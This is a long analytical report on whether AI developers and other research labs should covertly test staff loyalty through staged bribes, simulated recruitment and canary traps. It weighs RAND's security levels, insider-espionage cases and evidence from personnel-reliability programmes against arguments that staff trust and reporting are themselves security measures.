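# How covert loyalty testing affects trust, retention and whistleblowing in research labs

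## What covert loyalty testing is and how AI labs guard against insiders now

A covert loyalty test is a temptation or approach that an employer stages, without telling the employee it is a test, to find out whether they would betray the employer or report the contact. For example, a stranger at a conference might offer a researcher money for unpublished results, or a security team might send each member of a project a slightly different copy of the same memo and wait to see whether any copy leaks.

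Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, hold secrets that a single employee could steal. The most obvious are model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Research know-how is harder to protect because a short conversation can be enough to pass it on, and a rival who stole it could save years of work. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.

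Defenders of covert tests hold that only a surprise test shows how a person would respond to a real recruiter. Critics reply that staff who feel distrusted leave or stop raising concerns, which harms a laboratory's security more than the tests help it. A third group would test only people who have agreed in advance that they may be tested. Few studies have directly examined such tests inside research laboratories, and much of the argument therefore draws on evidence from office monitoring, espionage cases, weapons laboratories and research on whistleblowers.

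### The main forms

In a simulated recruitment approach, a tester poses as someone who wants secrets or help, such as a foreign agent, a rival company or an activist. The test would have to imitate real approaches, which vary widely. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list bribes, appeals to a grievance or a cause, long romantic relationships, and extortion, in which the recruiter often talks the target into a small breach and then threatens to expose it. They also describe elicitation, in which the adversary steers a seemingly innocent conversation so that the target gives away technical details without noticing. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) cites Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, who says that an approach may start with a business introduction, drinks or a dating app, and rarely begins with a request for secrets.

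A simulated approach will usually resemble either an offer or a friendly conversation, because an employer could hardly stage blackmail or a love affair. An employee who takes money for a file shows a willingness to betray, but one who talks too freely to a pleasant stranger may only be careless. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that researchers in this field value open discussion and may not recognise which details their employer regards as protected. A test based on friendly conversation therefore risks marking an honest person as disloyal. If genuine recruiters spend weeks on friendship before they ask for anything, a realistic test also has to deceive the employee for weeks.

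A staged bribe is more direct. The tester offers money or another benefit for a specific act, such as copying a file or lending an access badge. The employee can accept, refuse and report the offer, or refuse and say nothing. Silence is the hardest response to interpret, since it may mean the employee was tempted, felt embarrassed or simply thought the message was junk.

In a canary trap, different people receive slightly different versions of a sensitive text, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its recipient. In an AI laboratory, the text might be a training recipe with a few altered settings. The canary trap is a borderline case of covert loyalty testing because nobody makes an offer, but it tests everyone who receives a copy for as long as the document stays sensitive. The trap will also expose someone who takes the document to a regulator.

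A decoy file has an attractive name, sits where nobody has a work reason to open it, and alerts the security team when opened. It can catch people who are merely curious as well as thieves. A decoy channel is a contact point, such as a supposedly anonymous drop box for documents, that the security team secretly runs. It can catch people who believe they are reporting a danger.

Covert loyalty tests differ from several familiar security practices. In vetting, an employer looks into a person's history, finances and contacts, usually before granting access. Under open monitoring, staff know that the employer records activity on company systems and premises. In a polygraph examination, instruments record a person's bodily responses during an interview, with that person's knowledge. In a phishing drill, the employer sends staff a fake malicious email, and clicking on the link shows inattention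 rather than disloyalty.

An employer can test staff at random or run a sting on a particular suspect. A random test can fall on anyone with access, without grounds for suspicion, so almost everyone tested will be honest. A sting targets someone already suspected because of other evidence, such as unexplained downloads, and is more like a criminal investigation. Concerns about trust across a whole laboratory apply mainly to random tests, because a sting affects few people and the employer can explain the reason for it afterwards.

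### Insiders, leaks and trust

An insider is anyone with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or secrets. The term doesn't imply wrongdoing; an insider who secretly works for an outside party is a recruited insider. Leaking is passing confidential information to someone with no authority to have it, whatever the motive. Whistleblowing is reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the organisation. An engineer who tells the company's own safety board about a concealed defect is whistleblowing but not leaking. Giving confidential evidence of the defect to a newspaper is both, while selling that evidence to a competitor is only leaking.

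The distinction between leaking and whistleblowing matters when an employer investigates a leak. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese-language article on insider-risk hiring, says that OpenAI dismissed three researchers after a leak investigation. A leak may also be whistleblowing, because the word "leak" covers disclosures made for any motive.

Two further terms apply to people who pass a test as well as those who fail it. Perceived distrust is an employee's belief that the employer does not trust them. Someone who discovers that a friendly contact was a colleague in disguise may well come to believe this, even if the test was random and implied no suspicion of them. Psychological safety is the shared belief in a team that its members can raise problems or admit mistakes without punishment. Security depends on it because a laboratory can quickly contain a mistake, such as a file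 sent to the wrong address, only if the researcher responsible reports it.

### Staff security at AI developers in late 2026

The leading developers have been recruiting from intelligence and law enforcement. According to figures from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, which Ma cites from Reuters, Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence functions in 2026 up to mid-November, after 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22 in 2026, up from nine in 2025, and the chipmaker Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Most of the salaries are between $200,000 and $500,000. Former officials have also joined in senior roles: Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and Anthropic appointed David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, to its national security advisory council in 2025.

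According to Huxiu, OpenAI is advertising for a senior global security investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US government security clearance. The investigator will run inquiries lasting months and gather evidence from system logs, access records, digital forensics and interviews. In early 2024, the company had advertised for an insider-risk investigator with three years' experience, at a much lower salary. Anthropic has advertised an internal-risk post that includes sensitive interviews with staff, but also a post for an engineer who tracks outside attackers. Revelio's count of counterintelligence hires may therefore include people who never investigate a colleague.

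*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation of 24 November. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles, in which staff monitor its own employees, and told the newspaper that it uses strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. Meta bars other staff from the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

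Constantin reports that Anthropic, in the securities filing that preceded its stock-market listing in November, said people "seeking employment under false identities" had already targeted it and that it expected more of them. Anthropic also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. Better vetting may keep out impostors, but it cannot reveal that someone will come under pressure two years later. A simulated recruitment approach would test staff at that later stage. Companies include such warnings partly for legal protection, so the warning about pressure is not evidence that anyone at Anthropic has given way to it.

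In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, with using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken communications. The case has not come to trial, and the account of Alfozan's conduct comes from the FBI, the prosecutors and OpenAI. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's technical surveillance countermeasures team, which searches rooms for bugs, found a recorder on 30 September while sweeping a conference room where executives held confidential discussions. Someone had plugged it into the back of a television and covered it with toilet paper.

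The room had no camera. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that, according to the criminal complaint, cameras elsewhere in the offices recorded Alfozan near the room about six times in September, although he was not authorized to enter it. OpenAI says it used its own AI models to study the device and identify the employee who had planted it. It also installed a camera, which the FBI says filmed him in early October looking behind the television, where the recorder had been. The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. The company said at the time that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

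It is disputed whether Alfozan was working for anyone. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that prosecutors cited his frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, and that the judge refused bail in October because he was a flight risk. On 24 November the same judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting, quotes a defence motion saying prosecutors admitted they had found no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to presume their investigation was complete. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*, the judge cited insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government.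 Alfozan is charged with illegal recording, but there has been no finding that OpenAI employed a recruited insider.

None of these accounts involves a covert loyalty test. A search of a room turned up the recorder, and camera footage and analysis of the device pointed to a suspect. The camera OpenAI added afterwards comes closest to a sting, but the company was watching a place the culprit might return to, not tempting anyone. If the complaint is accurate, an employee without permission to use the executives' conference room could walk into it, and a better lock would have addressed that more directly than any loyalty test.

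The accounts of staff security by Ma, Constantin and Huxiu describe hiring, vetting, access controls, monitoring, investigations and interviews. They also don't mention any frontier developer that runs simulated recruitment approaches on its employees. The absence of fake recruiters from press coverage is weak evidence either way, because a company that used them would have good reason to keep quiet, and the term "insider-risk monitoring" is broad enough to cover a range of practices. Whether any developer runs such tests remains an open question.

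### RAND's five levels of protection

Drawing on a workshop, interviews and a literature review, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues defines five levels of security that labs could adopt for research insights, each matched to a stronger attacker. The levels describe the protection a company would probably need against a given attacker, but the company must decide which secrets deserve it. The table lists the main staff measures added at each level.

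| Level | Attacker | Staff measures added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs with a few days and up to $1,000 | Confidentiality agreements that expressly cover research insights |
| 2 | A lone professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Security training, exit procedures for leavers, whistleblower reporting and protection |
| 3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Screening of new hires, random compliance spot checks, software that flags unusual behaviour |
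| 4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations, with up to $10 million for each | Canary traps, insider-risk surveillance, disclosure of relationships, travel approval, mandatory holidays, exit searches |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states, with up to $1 billion for each | Government clearance or an equivalent, no remote work, travel restrictions, possibly living quarters on site |

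The authors place whistleblower protection among the early measures, which they regard as good industry practice at little cost. It consists of policies and mechanisms that let staff report security concerns, including abuses by insiders, without fear of reprisal. Because it covers security concerns, a researcher who believes that a model is dangerous, or that managers have misled the public about it, might need a different channel.

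At level 3 an insider-threat programme becomes essential, because one knowledgeable employee can be all a thief needs. The spot checks select people at random, as random loyalty tests do, but have little else in common with them. An inspector checks workspaces, device use and the handling of sensitive material to see whether staff follow security procedures, and the company uses the results to improve training and policy. Software also builds a profile of each user's normal behaviour and raises an alert when that behaviour changes, for instance when someone suddenly reads far more files. The authors expect staff to notice the constraints from this level on.

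Level 4 measures reach much further into staff's working and private lives. Insider-risk surveillance combines building-entry logs, travel to high-risk places, unusual meetings and the content of communications, and a designated team reviews marked departures from the normal pattern. Staff with access to the most sensitive material must disclose any relationship that could expose them to a conflict of interest or coercion. Level 4 also includes canary traps, listed as deliberate misinformation, such as altered training recipes and parameter settings. In a research laboratory, an altered recipe can mislead colleagues who rely on it.

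Canary traps are the only one of these additions that meets the definition of a covert loyalty test. The scheme also adopts the measures in RAND's 2024 report on model weights, so the additions alone are not a complete security programme.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely chiefly on compartments to guard against an operative whom a foreign state has planted on the staff. At level 4, encryption separates areas of research so that no single insider can assemble the full set of a company's methods. This limits what any one employee can give away, and it does not require the company to know who is loyal. The authors concede that detecting a planted operative remains difficult, and they describe the cleared staff of level 5 as a more direct but still imperfect defence.

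The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that insiders and human spying are primary risks and that personnel security deserves investment. Measures that would seriously harm productivity, collaboration and organisational culture were highly controversial. Neither side generally denied that strong security was needed or that these measures had serious drawbacks, but they disagreed about whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks in a particular organisation. Their agreement that the drawbacks are serious is a professional judgement about whole packages of measures, and it leaves open how many researchers would leave, or keep a concern to themselves, if a laboratory adopted them.

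## The case for testing staff without their knowledge

The argument for covert tests starts from the risk that a single employee with access may be enough for a laboratory to lose a model or an important idea. Vetting looks at someone's past, but a recruiter may approach them years after they start work, and hardly anyone can predict how they would respond to a skilled recruiter. On this view, a laboratory can learn how well its staff resist only by approaching them realistically and without warning.

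Several security specialists defend parts of this argument, but only some recommend testing people covertly. Others recommend only stricter vetting, closer monitoring or tighter limits on access.

### One employee can be enough

Gladstone AI, which advises US federal agencies, interviewed current and former researchers at leading laboratories for *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), its plan for a secure national effort to build AI far beyond human ability. The researchers generally believed that some individual insights could let a rival train frontier models ten times more efficiently, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes. Locks and download limits cannot prevent a conversation, so keeping research ideas secret depends heavily on what employees choose to say.

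Model weights are too large to pass on in conversation, but they are vulnerable if many people can copy them. Sella Nevo, first author of RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), gave an example in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (*Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, 2024). Suppose a chief executive is 98% confident in each of 50 employees who have full access to the weights. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of them leaks the weights is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, even though the company has good reason to trust each of them.

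A company could improve those odds by giving fewer people access. With 20 people at the same 98% level of confidence, the chance of no leak rises to about 67%. It could also try to make each person more reliable. With 50 people at 99.5%, the chance is about 78%. Nevo recommends the first approach. Supporters of covert tests hope to achieve the second, but a test makes the staff more reliable only if it removes or deters people who would otherwise leak. Nevo uses the 98% figure as an illustration, not a measured rate.

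The threat of espionage is widely accepted. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called Chinese industrial espionage a primary concern for leading laboratories (War on the Rocks, 2025). People disagree about whether deceiving staff is a good way to reduce the threat.

### Trusted colleagues and the limits of vetting

In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) collected security failures from nuclear sites, intelligence agencies, banks and bodyguard units. They found that organisations which regard their staff as a carefully chosen elite often stress everyone's loyalty, partly to keep up morale. Managers can then come to believe that only other organisations face insider threats. Managers also tend to assume that a well-liked employee must be trustworthy, which is known as the halo effect. Frontier AI developers hire selectively and often appeal to a shared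 mission, so they seem open to the same mistakes.

Vetting offers only partial protection. As Bunn and Sagan point out, the CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed polygraph examinations, and other insiders had nothing to hide when they were hired. Leonid Smirnov had worked at a Russian nuclear site for many years before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. Outsiders can also find employees to recruit more easily than before. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* warns that social media platforms which mix professional and personal life expose staff with valuable technical knowledge to manipulation by outsiders.

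Gladstone AI recommends much more vetting and monitoring. It wants investigators to cross-check where employees have travelled and where their relatives live. Employers would monitor communications continuously, and staff would hand over personal phones and laptops for review. The firm also wants a faster security clearance that draws on more data, because intelligence professionals told it that the existing Top Secret process is slow and misses even public information.

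Much of this plan responds to pressure from the Chinese state. Former officials told Gladstone AI that Chinese security services target ethnic Chinese researchers, including some US citizens, by punishing their relatives in China. Vetting based on family ties would therefore affect ethnic Chinese researchers most, though most of them have done nothing wrong. Random tests would at least treat all staff alike, but they could not imitate the kind of pressure that worries Gladstone AI most.

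The case of Bruce Ivins shows how much harm a trusted scientist can do. Ivins was a senior anthrax researcher at the US Army's infectious-disease institute. In autumn 2001, someone mailed at least five letters containing anthrax spores to reporters and politicians. At least 22 people contracted anthrax, and five died. The Justice Department concluded that Ivins had sent the letters, but he died in 2008 without standing trial.

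Bunn and Sagan accept that conclusion as the best available reading of the evidence. They think Ivins probably did not intend to kill anyone. He apparently wanted to revive national interest in the anthrax threat, which would bring money and attention to his field and to a vaccine he had helped develop. They conclude that screening for loyalty cannot protect an organisation from people who act on terrible judgement, whether for private reasons or for a distorted idea of the public good. The case supports the warning against trusting colleagues too readily, but it is poor evidence for simulated recruitment, because Ivins had no foreign recruiter and might well have refused a stranger's bribe and reported it.

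### How a recruiter hides

The best argument for realistic tests comes from RAND's account of human intelligence, the use of people to obtain secrets. An adversary need not reveal who they are or what they want when recruiting an employee. Many people imagine that the adversary must openly ask the employee to betray the company, a request that a loyal employee would refuse and report, exposing the adversary. Posing as someone else lowers the adversary's risk and lets them fit the story to the employee's ideals. For example, a recruiter might talk about openness to an employee who thinks the laboratory should be more open, or offer a plan that would supposedly slow AI progress to one who thinks it should be slower.

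A recruiter can also disguise the payment. In RAND's example, the recruiter pays an employee to try out a new product, so the employee never sees the money as a bribe. Nevo described another disguise to Rodriguez and Harris, in which someone poses as a journalist and promises to report on a model's capabilities in the interest of safety.

Because of these methods, a laboratory cannot simply ask its staff whether they would sell secrets. Most people would picture an obvious bribe of millions and sincerely answer no, but they might help a friendly campaigner for openness without thinking of it as betrayal. The claim that people cannot predict their own behaviour is plausible, but it is an inference from how recruiters work, not an experimental result.

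However, the same methods make a fair test hard to design. Offering cash for a file tests whether staff resist a crude approach, which a capable recruiter can avoid. Posing as a journalist or a safety campaigner is more realistic, but an honest researcher may share the concerns the tester raises and respond in order to warn the public about a danger. Failing a test is therefore weaker evidence of disloyalty the more closely the test follows RAND's description.

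A single test, like vetting, assesses loyalty at only one point in time. An employee who turns down a fake recruiter in January may still accept a real offer in June, after a divorce or a lost promotion. Repeated tests would help, but each one gives staff another chance to discover the deception.

### Why a test has to be a surprise

Security exercises at Y-12, a US nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, show that a test can be a poor measure of how guards would handle a real attack when they know about it in advance. The site's security contractor, Wackenhut, earned $2.2 million in bonuses for its guards' performance in mock attacks. As Bunn and Sagan recount, the US Department of Energy's inspector general found in 2004 that managers had told guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the attackers would target and how many attackers would come. The company also swapped in its best-prepared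 guards, and several participants said that defenders had disabled the sensors that recorded hits on them.

Bunn and Sagan conclude that a test staff know about does not truly test the system. They urge managers to test as realistically as they can, but warn that full realism may compromise safety or endanger the testers. Their advice is close to the case for covert loyalty tests, but it concerns guards, alarms and procedures, and they do not propose tempting individual employees.

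They do ask managers to consider how they could test whether staff report worrying behaviour by colleagues. In one study they cite, 97% of insiders who sabotaged computer systems had already drawn the attention of supervisors or co-workers, but their organisations ignored the signs. The proportion was lower in a US Defense Department study, cited by RAND, of employees convicted of taking protected material. People had noticed concerning behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of those cases. Better reporting might have stopped some of those thefts earlier. In the other cases there was apparently nothing for a colleague to report, but a covert test might have found something.

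### Who recommends covert tests of people

The most direct recommendation comes from Roger Johnston, who worked on security vulnerabilities at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. In *Talk for the 58th Annual ASIS Meeting*, his slides for a 2012 conference of security professionals, he suggests "bribery anti-stings", in which an organisation would occasionally offer bribes to randomly chosen employees, contractors, vendors and consultants. Anyone who refused and reported the bribe would keep the money, and the organisation would publicly praise them as a hero.

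Johnston says staff must have at least two days to reject and report the offer, and the organisation must often remind everyone that they have to report bribes and explain how. He also notes that the tests raise legal questions about entrapment (inducing someone to commit an offence they would not otherwise have committed). *Under-Utilized Methods for Mitigating the Insider Threat* (Johnston, 2012), a separate set of slides, calls for on-the-spot awards for good security practice and an end to scapegoating. His proposal is advice from an experienced practitioner, and the slides do not report a trial of it.

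RAND also recommends some tests of staff. Its 2024 report sets out five security levels for model weights, similar to those Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later proposed for research insights. At level 2, the security team runs phishing drills and similar exercises. At level 3, employees learn to recognise an approach and get clear instructions for reporting it. RAND would prefer that the security team also stage attacks to check whether employees report them. These could include a simulated recruitment approach, although RAND doesn't specify one.

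RAND lists "occasional employee integrity testing" at level 4 but does not say what form it should take. In police work, an integrity test is often a staged temptation, such as a wallet full of cash left where an officer will find it. In recruitment, the term usually means a questionnaire about honesty. RAND's wording could cover either, so it permits covert tests of staff without clearly requiring them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues build on the 2024 measures, so a laboratory that fully adopted their fourth level would also take on integrity testing.

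The recommendation carries limited weight. RAND interviewed 32 experts, only two of whom specialised in insider threats, and warns that not all of them supported every measure. As in the later study, the experts disagreed most about measures likely to harm a laboratory's culture. RAND also presents the levels as a guide for security teams, not as a standard they must meet.

Other prominent advocates of tougher security do not go as far. The readable parts of Gladstone AI's chapter on personnel security, which the firm published with some passages blacked out, propose surveillance and insider-threat programmes but no staged approaches. When Rodriguez asked Nevo how to defend against human recruiters, he suggested giving fewer people access, building a culture in which staff recognise and report approaches, and setting technical limits that stop any one person from copying the weights.

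### What the security view must show

Supporters of covert tests first need evidence that the tests catch or deter insiders. RAND says it is unclear how well integrity tests predict behaviour. It also says that at least some forms have deterred misconduct, but cites no study for this. Deterrence is plausible because employees who know that tests occur cannot be sure whether an offer of money is real. Even someone tempted by the money has a reason to report the offer, especially if the employer lets them keep the payment, as Johnston suggests.

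This reasoning is weaker for an insider who is already spying for someone. That person knows their real contact and can safely report any stranger who approaches them. An insider on the security team may even know when the tests will happen. Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence officer who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's database for his own name to see whether he was under investigation, and avoided posts that would have required a polygraph.

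Covert tests also have to offer protection that simpler measures don't. The Washington Times (2024) reported that during Gladstone AI's earlier inquiry, investigators heard of laboratory staff taking their work laptops to coffee shops and running experiments without proper supervision. A former OpenAI researcher later told Gladstone about a flaw that he believed would have let any employee remove model weights undetected. He said it went unaddressed for months. Fixing such a flaw stops any disloyal employee from using it, including those a test would miss.

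Supporters must also show that the harm to honest staff is small. *America's Superintelligence Project* acknowledges that strict personnel security slows research and frustrates researchers, but suggests that many of the best would probably accept it because they see their work as a calling and would not want to be left behind. This guess is about surveillance and remote, high-security sites, and researchers might react differently to colleagues who deceive them.

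Johnston's rewards could reduce resentment among staff who report a fake bribe, but they would not help an honest employee who deleted a strange message and later learned that the employer had recorded a failure. Such resentment could become a security problem. In the study of computer sabotage that Bunn and Sagan cite, 92% of the attacks followed a negative event at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute with the employer. The figure does not measure how many resentful employees turn to sabotage, and the share is surely tiny. But Bunn and Sagan add that disgruntled staff are much less likely to report suspicious behaviour, and a laboratory that tests its staff covertly still relies on those reports.

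## The case against, which treats staff trust as a security measure

Opponents of covert tests argue that a security team sees only part of what happens in a laboratory. An employee may be the only person who knows that a stranger asked odd questions at a conference, or that a colleague has become bitter and secretive. A laboratory can order staff to report such things, but it usually cannot tell when someone keeps quiet. Reports therefore depend on trust, they argue, and a test that damages trust can make a laboratory less secure even if it catches somebody.

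Suppose recruiters approach ten employees in a year and seven of them report it. If resentment over a covert test cuts that number to five, the security team misses two more approaches and has no way of knowing it. The test would be worth running only if it prevented more harm than those missed reports allowed. It might also remind people to report, which would raise the number, so the case against testing depends on which effect is larger.

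### How support is meant to lower insider risk

The most developed form of this view is positive deterrence, which means lowering insider risk by supporting staff and treating them fairly, so that fewer want to do harm. Moore, Perl and colleagues (2016) set out the idea in *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*, a study by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute for the US Defense Department. They accept that employers need rules, monitoring and punishment, but argue that relying on these too heavily alienates staff and can add to the threat.

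Their account centres on perceived organisational support, an employee's belief that the employer values their work, cares about their well-being and treats them fairly. *Reducing insider risk through positive deterrence*, a later article on the same research, points out that most people behind insider incidents started out loyal. Typically, an employee comes under stress at work or at home, and the employer handles it badly. The employee feels let down, becomes disgruntled and, in rare cases, turns to sabotage, theft or espionage. An employee who feels supported is more likely to get through the same stress without turning against the employer.

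The article also distinguishes three reasons why people follow rules: they want a reward or fear punishment, they value their relationship with the organisation, or they share its goals. Monitoring and sanctions work through reward and punishment. People who identify with an organisation or share its goals tend to follow its rules more fully than those who merely comply. Tighter control can also provoke resistance from people who resent limits on their freedom and privacy, which limits how much security it can provide. By this reasoning, letting staff keep the money from a fake bribe, as Johnston proposes, is another external reward and would do little to build commitment.

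Positive deterrence still allows checks on staff. The article recommends pairing monitoring with more say for employees over their work, and pairing sanctions with a confidential grievance procedure. It also recommends that investigators look for evidence that clears a suspect as well as evidence that incriminates them. The objection to covert tests extends this argument. Open monitoring at least lets employees know they are being monitored, whereas a staged friendship exploits their goodwill towards a stranger and may make them wary of colleagues too.

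### The evidence for positive deterrence

Moore and colleagues first examined three cases in which disgruntled insiders had deliberately caused harm. They used public sources to score each insider from −2 to +2 on engagement with the job, perceived support and relations with co-workers. Perceived support was negative in all three cases, engagement in two, and relations with co-workers in one. Because the researchers had chosen cases of disgruntlement, they were almost certain to find low perceived support. They also had no comparison group of employees who felt just as badly treated but caused no harm.

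In August 2016 they surveyed specialists in an information-sharing group on insider threats. Twenty-three gave usable answers, each from a different organisation. Because people who steal or sabotage are unlikely to report it honestly, the specialists estimated how often computer-related theft and sabotage occurred in their organisation, and how supported and fairly treated its staff felt. Each extra point of perceived support was associated with 1.04 points less misbehaviour (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 2.71), and each extra point of perceived fairness with 0.35 points less (0.12 to 0.78).

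These results are statistically significant but fragile. Only 22% of the respondents answered every question, and the researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates. They recruited through professional contacts rather than at random, and they say the findings cannot be generalised to other organisations or show cause and effect. A specialist with a low opinion of their employer might rate both its treatment of staff and the staff's conduct poorly, which would produce a correlation even if support had no effect on conduct. Frequent theft might also lead managers to treat everyone more harshly, rather than the reverse.

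The study's third part is a computer simulation of an organisation with about 1,000 employees. At any time about 150 are disgruntled, and each year 0.2% of the disgruntled group cause an incident, which gives about six incidents in 20 years. When the researchers made employees 50% slower to become dissatisfied and 50% quicker to recover, incidents fell by half. This result follows largely from the assumption that disgruntlement causes incidents, so it is not independent evidence for that assumption.

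If covert tests raised the number of disgruntled employees from 150 to 200, the simulation's 0.2% rate would imply two more incidents over 20 years. A testing programme would then have to prevent more than two comparable incidents to improve security overall. But the 0.2% rate is an assumption, and at an AI developer a single theft of model weights could matter more than many small acts of sabotage.

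Later work has added little direct proof. *Reducing insider risk through positive deterrence* cites a 2021 follow-up by Carnegie Mellon's security institute, CyLab, which surveyed members of the same information-sharing group. Many worried that too much control would infringe staff rights, slow work, undermine trust and drive away valued employees. Their concerns are worth hearing because they run insider-risk programmes, but the survey did not compare incidents before and after an employer changed its practices. Moore and colleagues also cite several studies that link perceived support to less misconduct at work. But most misconduct is far less serious than espionage, and its causes may differ.

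Positive deterrence is therefore a plausible theory with little evidence on the points that matter most. It gives employers a reason to avoid needless resentment, but it does not predict how much resentment a covert test would cause. Any estimate of that has to come from experiments on distrust and monitoring.

### The choice after the anthrax letters

US biosecurity advisers faced a similar choice after investigators blamed Bruce Ivins, an army scientist, for the anthrax letters of 2001. The government wanted to know how to ensure that people who worked with "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that US rules treat as severe threats, were reliable. It could have copied the personnel reliability programmes of nuclear and chemical weapons sites, which may include psychological and drug tests, polygraphs, credit checks and continuing monitoring. These checks raise the same question as staged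 temptations, which is how much to burden many honest researchers to find a few dangerous ones.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advised against a compulsory national personnel reliability programme. Its *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) notes that scientists already had to pass a federal check for criminal records and terrorist ties, and that fewer than 1% of applicants failed it. The board found little evidence that further assessments could identify an insider threat. Credit checks, for example, would flag graduate students with ordinary debts, and no objective rule could link debt to reliability.

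NSABB also feared that a heavy programme might lead talented young researchers to choose fields with fewer restrictions. Those who stayed might become isolated from other scientists, which could itself raise the risk of an insider attack. The board concluded that a national programme might eventually do more damage to public health and national security than the insiders it was meant to stop, but it left individual institutions free to set up their own programmes.

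The board preferred to strengthen the existing federal check and build what it called a culture of responsibility. It said heads of laboratories should know their staff well enough to notice a change in behaviour. Training should explain what to report and to whom, and how the institution protects both the person who reports and the person reported. The board wanted people to stop seeing such reports as "snitching", since most worrying behaviour comes from temporary problems such as a divorce or a death in the family. Junior researchers would need a clear way to report concerns about senior ones.

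NSABB demanded stronger evidence for tests than for culture. It rejected additional assessments partly for lack of evidence, yet it favoured engaged leadership largely because the people it consulted often named it as the best defence. This preference is sensible if good leadership has few drawbacks and is useful anyway, but those people's opinions do not show that it stops insider threats.

*Issues Related to Personnel Reliability*, a chapter of a National Research Council committee's report, also from 2009, recommended keeping the federal check but allowing wider appeals. Of 31,349 applications, 192 had failed the check. A disqualifying offence barred someone permanently, however long ago it had happened. Applicants could appeal to correct factual errors, but not to have the circumstances considered.

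The committee's first recommendation was to foster a culture of trust and responsibility. It reasoned that dangerous insiders are too rare for any available test to pick them out accurately, but that few people turn to violence or betrayal without showing warning signs. Colleagues are the most likely to notice these, provided they know what to look for. Mandatory reporting will not work without trust, and it can backfire if it is introduced after an incident and staff see it as punishment. The committee wanted reporting to be simple, with timely answers and protection from retaliation.

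The National Academies chapter also contains two cautions for anyone using it to argue against covert tests. Specialists in personnel screening had long worried that an unfair process could make even successful applicants resentful, but the committee found no clear evidence that screening changed how people behaved once hired. It also questioned whether staff who were used to reporting safety concerns about colleagues would report security concerns too. Telling a supervisor that a friend is too tired to handle a pathogen is easier than reporting something that could start a criminal investigation.

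The government then asked NSABB for practical advice. Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Guidance for enhancing personnel reliability and strengthening the culture of responsibility* summarises the resulting report, which covers hiring, management and leadership, and recommends that institutions assess the unintended consequences of any measure they adopt. The report also discusses video monitoring and the "two-person rule", under which nobody works alone with dangerous material, as potentially useful local practices. In 2010 a presidential order required agencies to identify the most dangerous agents. Revised regulations in 2012 required laboratories holding these agents to assess staff before and after granting them access, partly through reports by staff about themselves and their colleagues. This policy went further than NSABB had advised in 2009, but left much of the method to each laboratory.

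The comparison with AI has limits. Most select agents occur in nature, so NSABB could argue that even perfect laboratory security would only partly reduce the danger. Model weights exist only where someone has stored them, so preventing their theft would reduce the danger more. Many pathogen researchers also worked in universities with a long tradition of openness, while staff at frontier AI developers already accept commercial secrecy.

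### What OpenAI staff told their managers

Recent events at OpenAI show how much employees can know about weak security. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report from November, draws on five people familiar with the company's practices. They said staff had been raising security concerns with senior leaders and the board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some of those employees believed outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information fairly easily.

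One concern was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository. Anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search that much material. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one doesn't contain model weights. According to one source, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026.

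People who used the repository every day could see the problem with it, which no staged bribe would have revealed. Managers could learn about the problem by listening to them.

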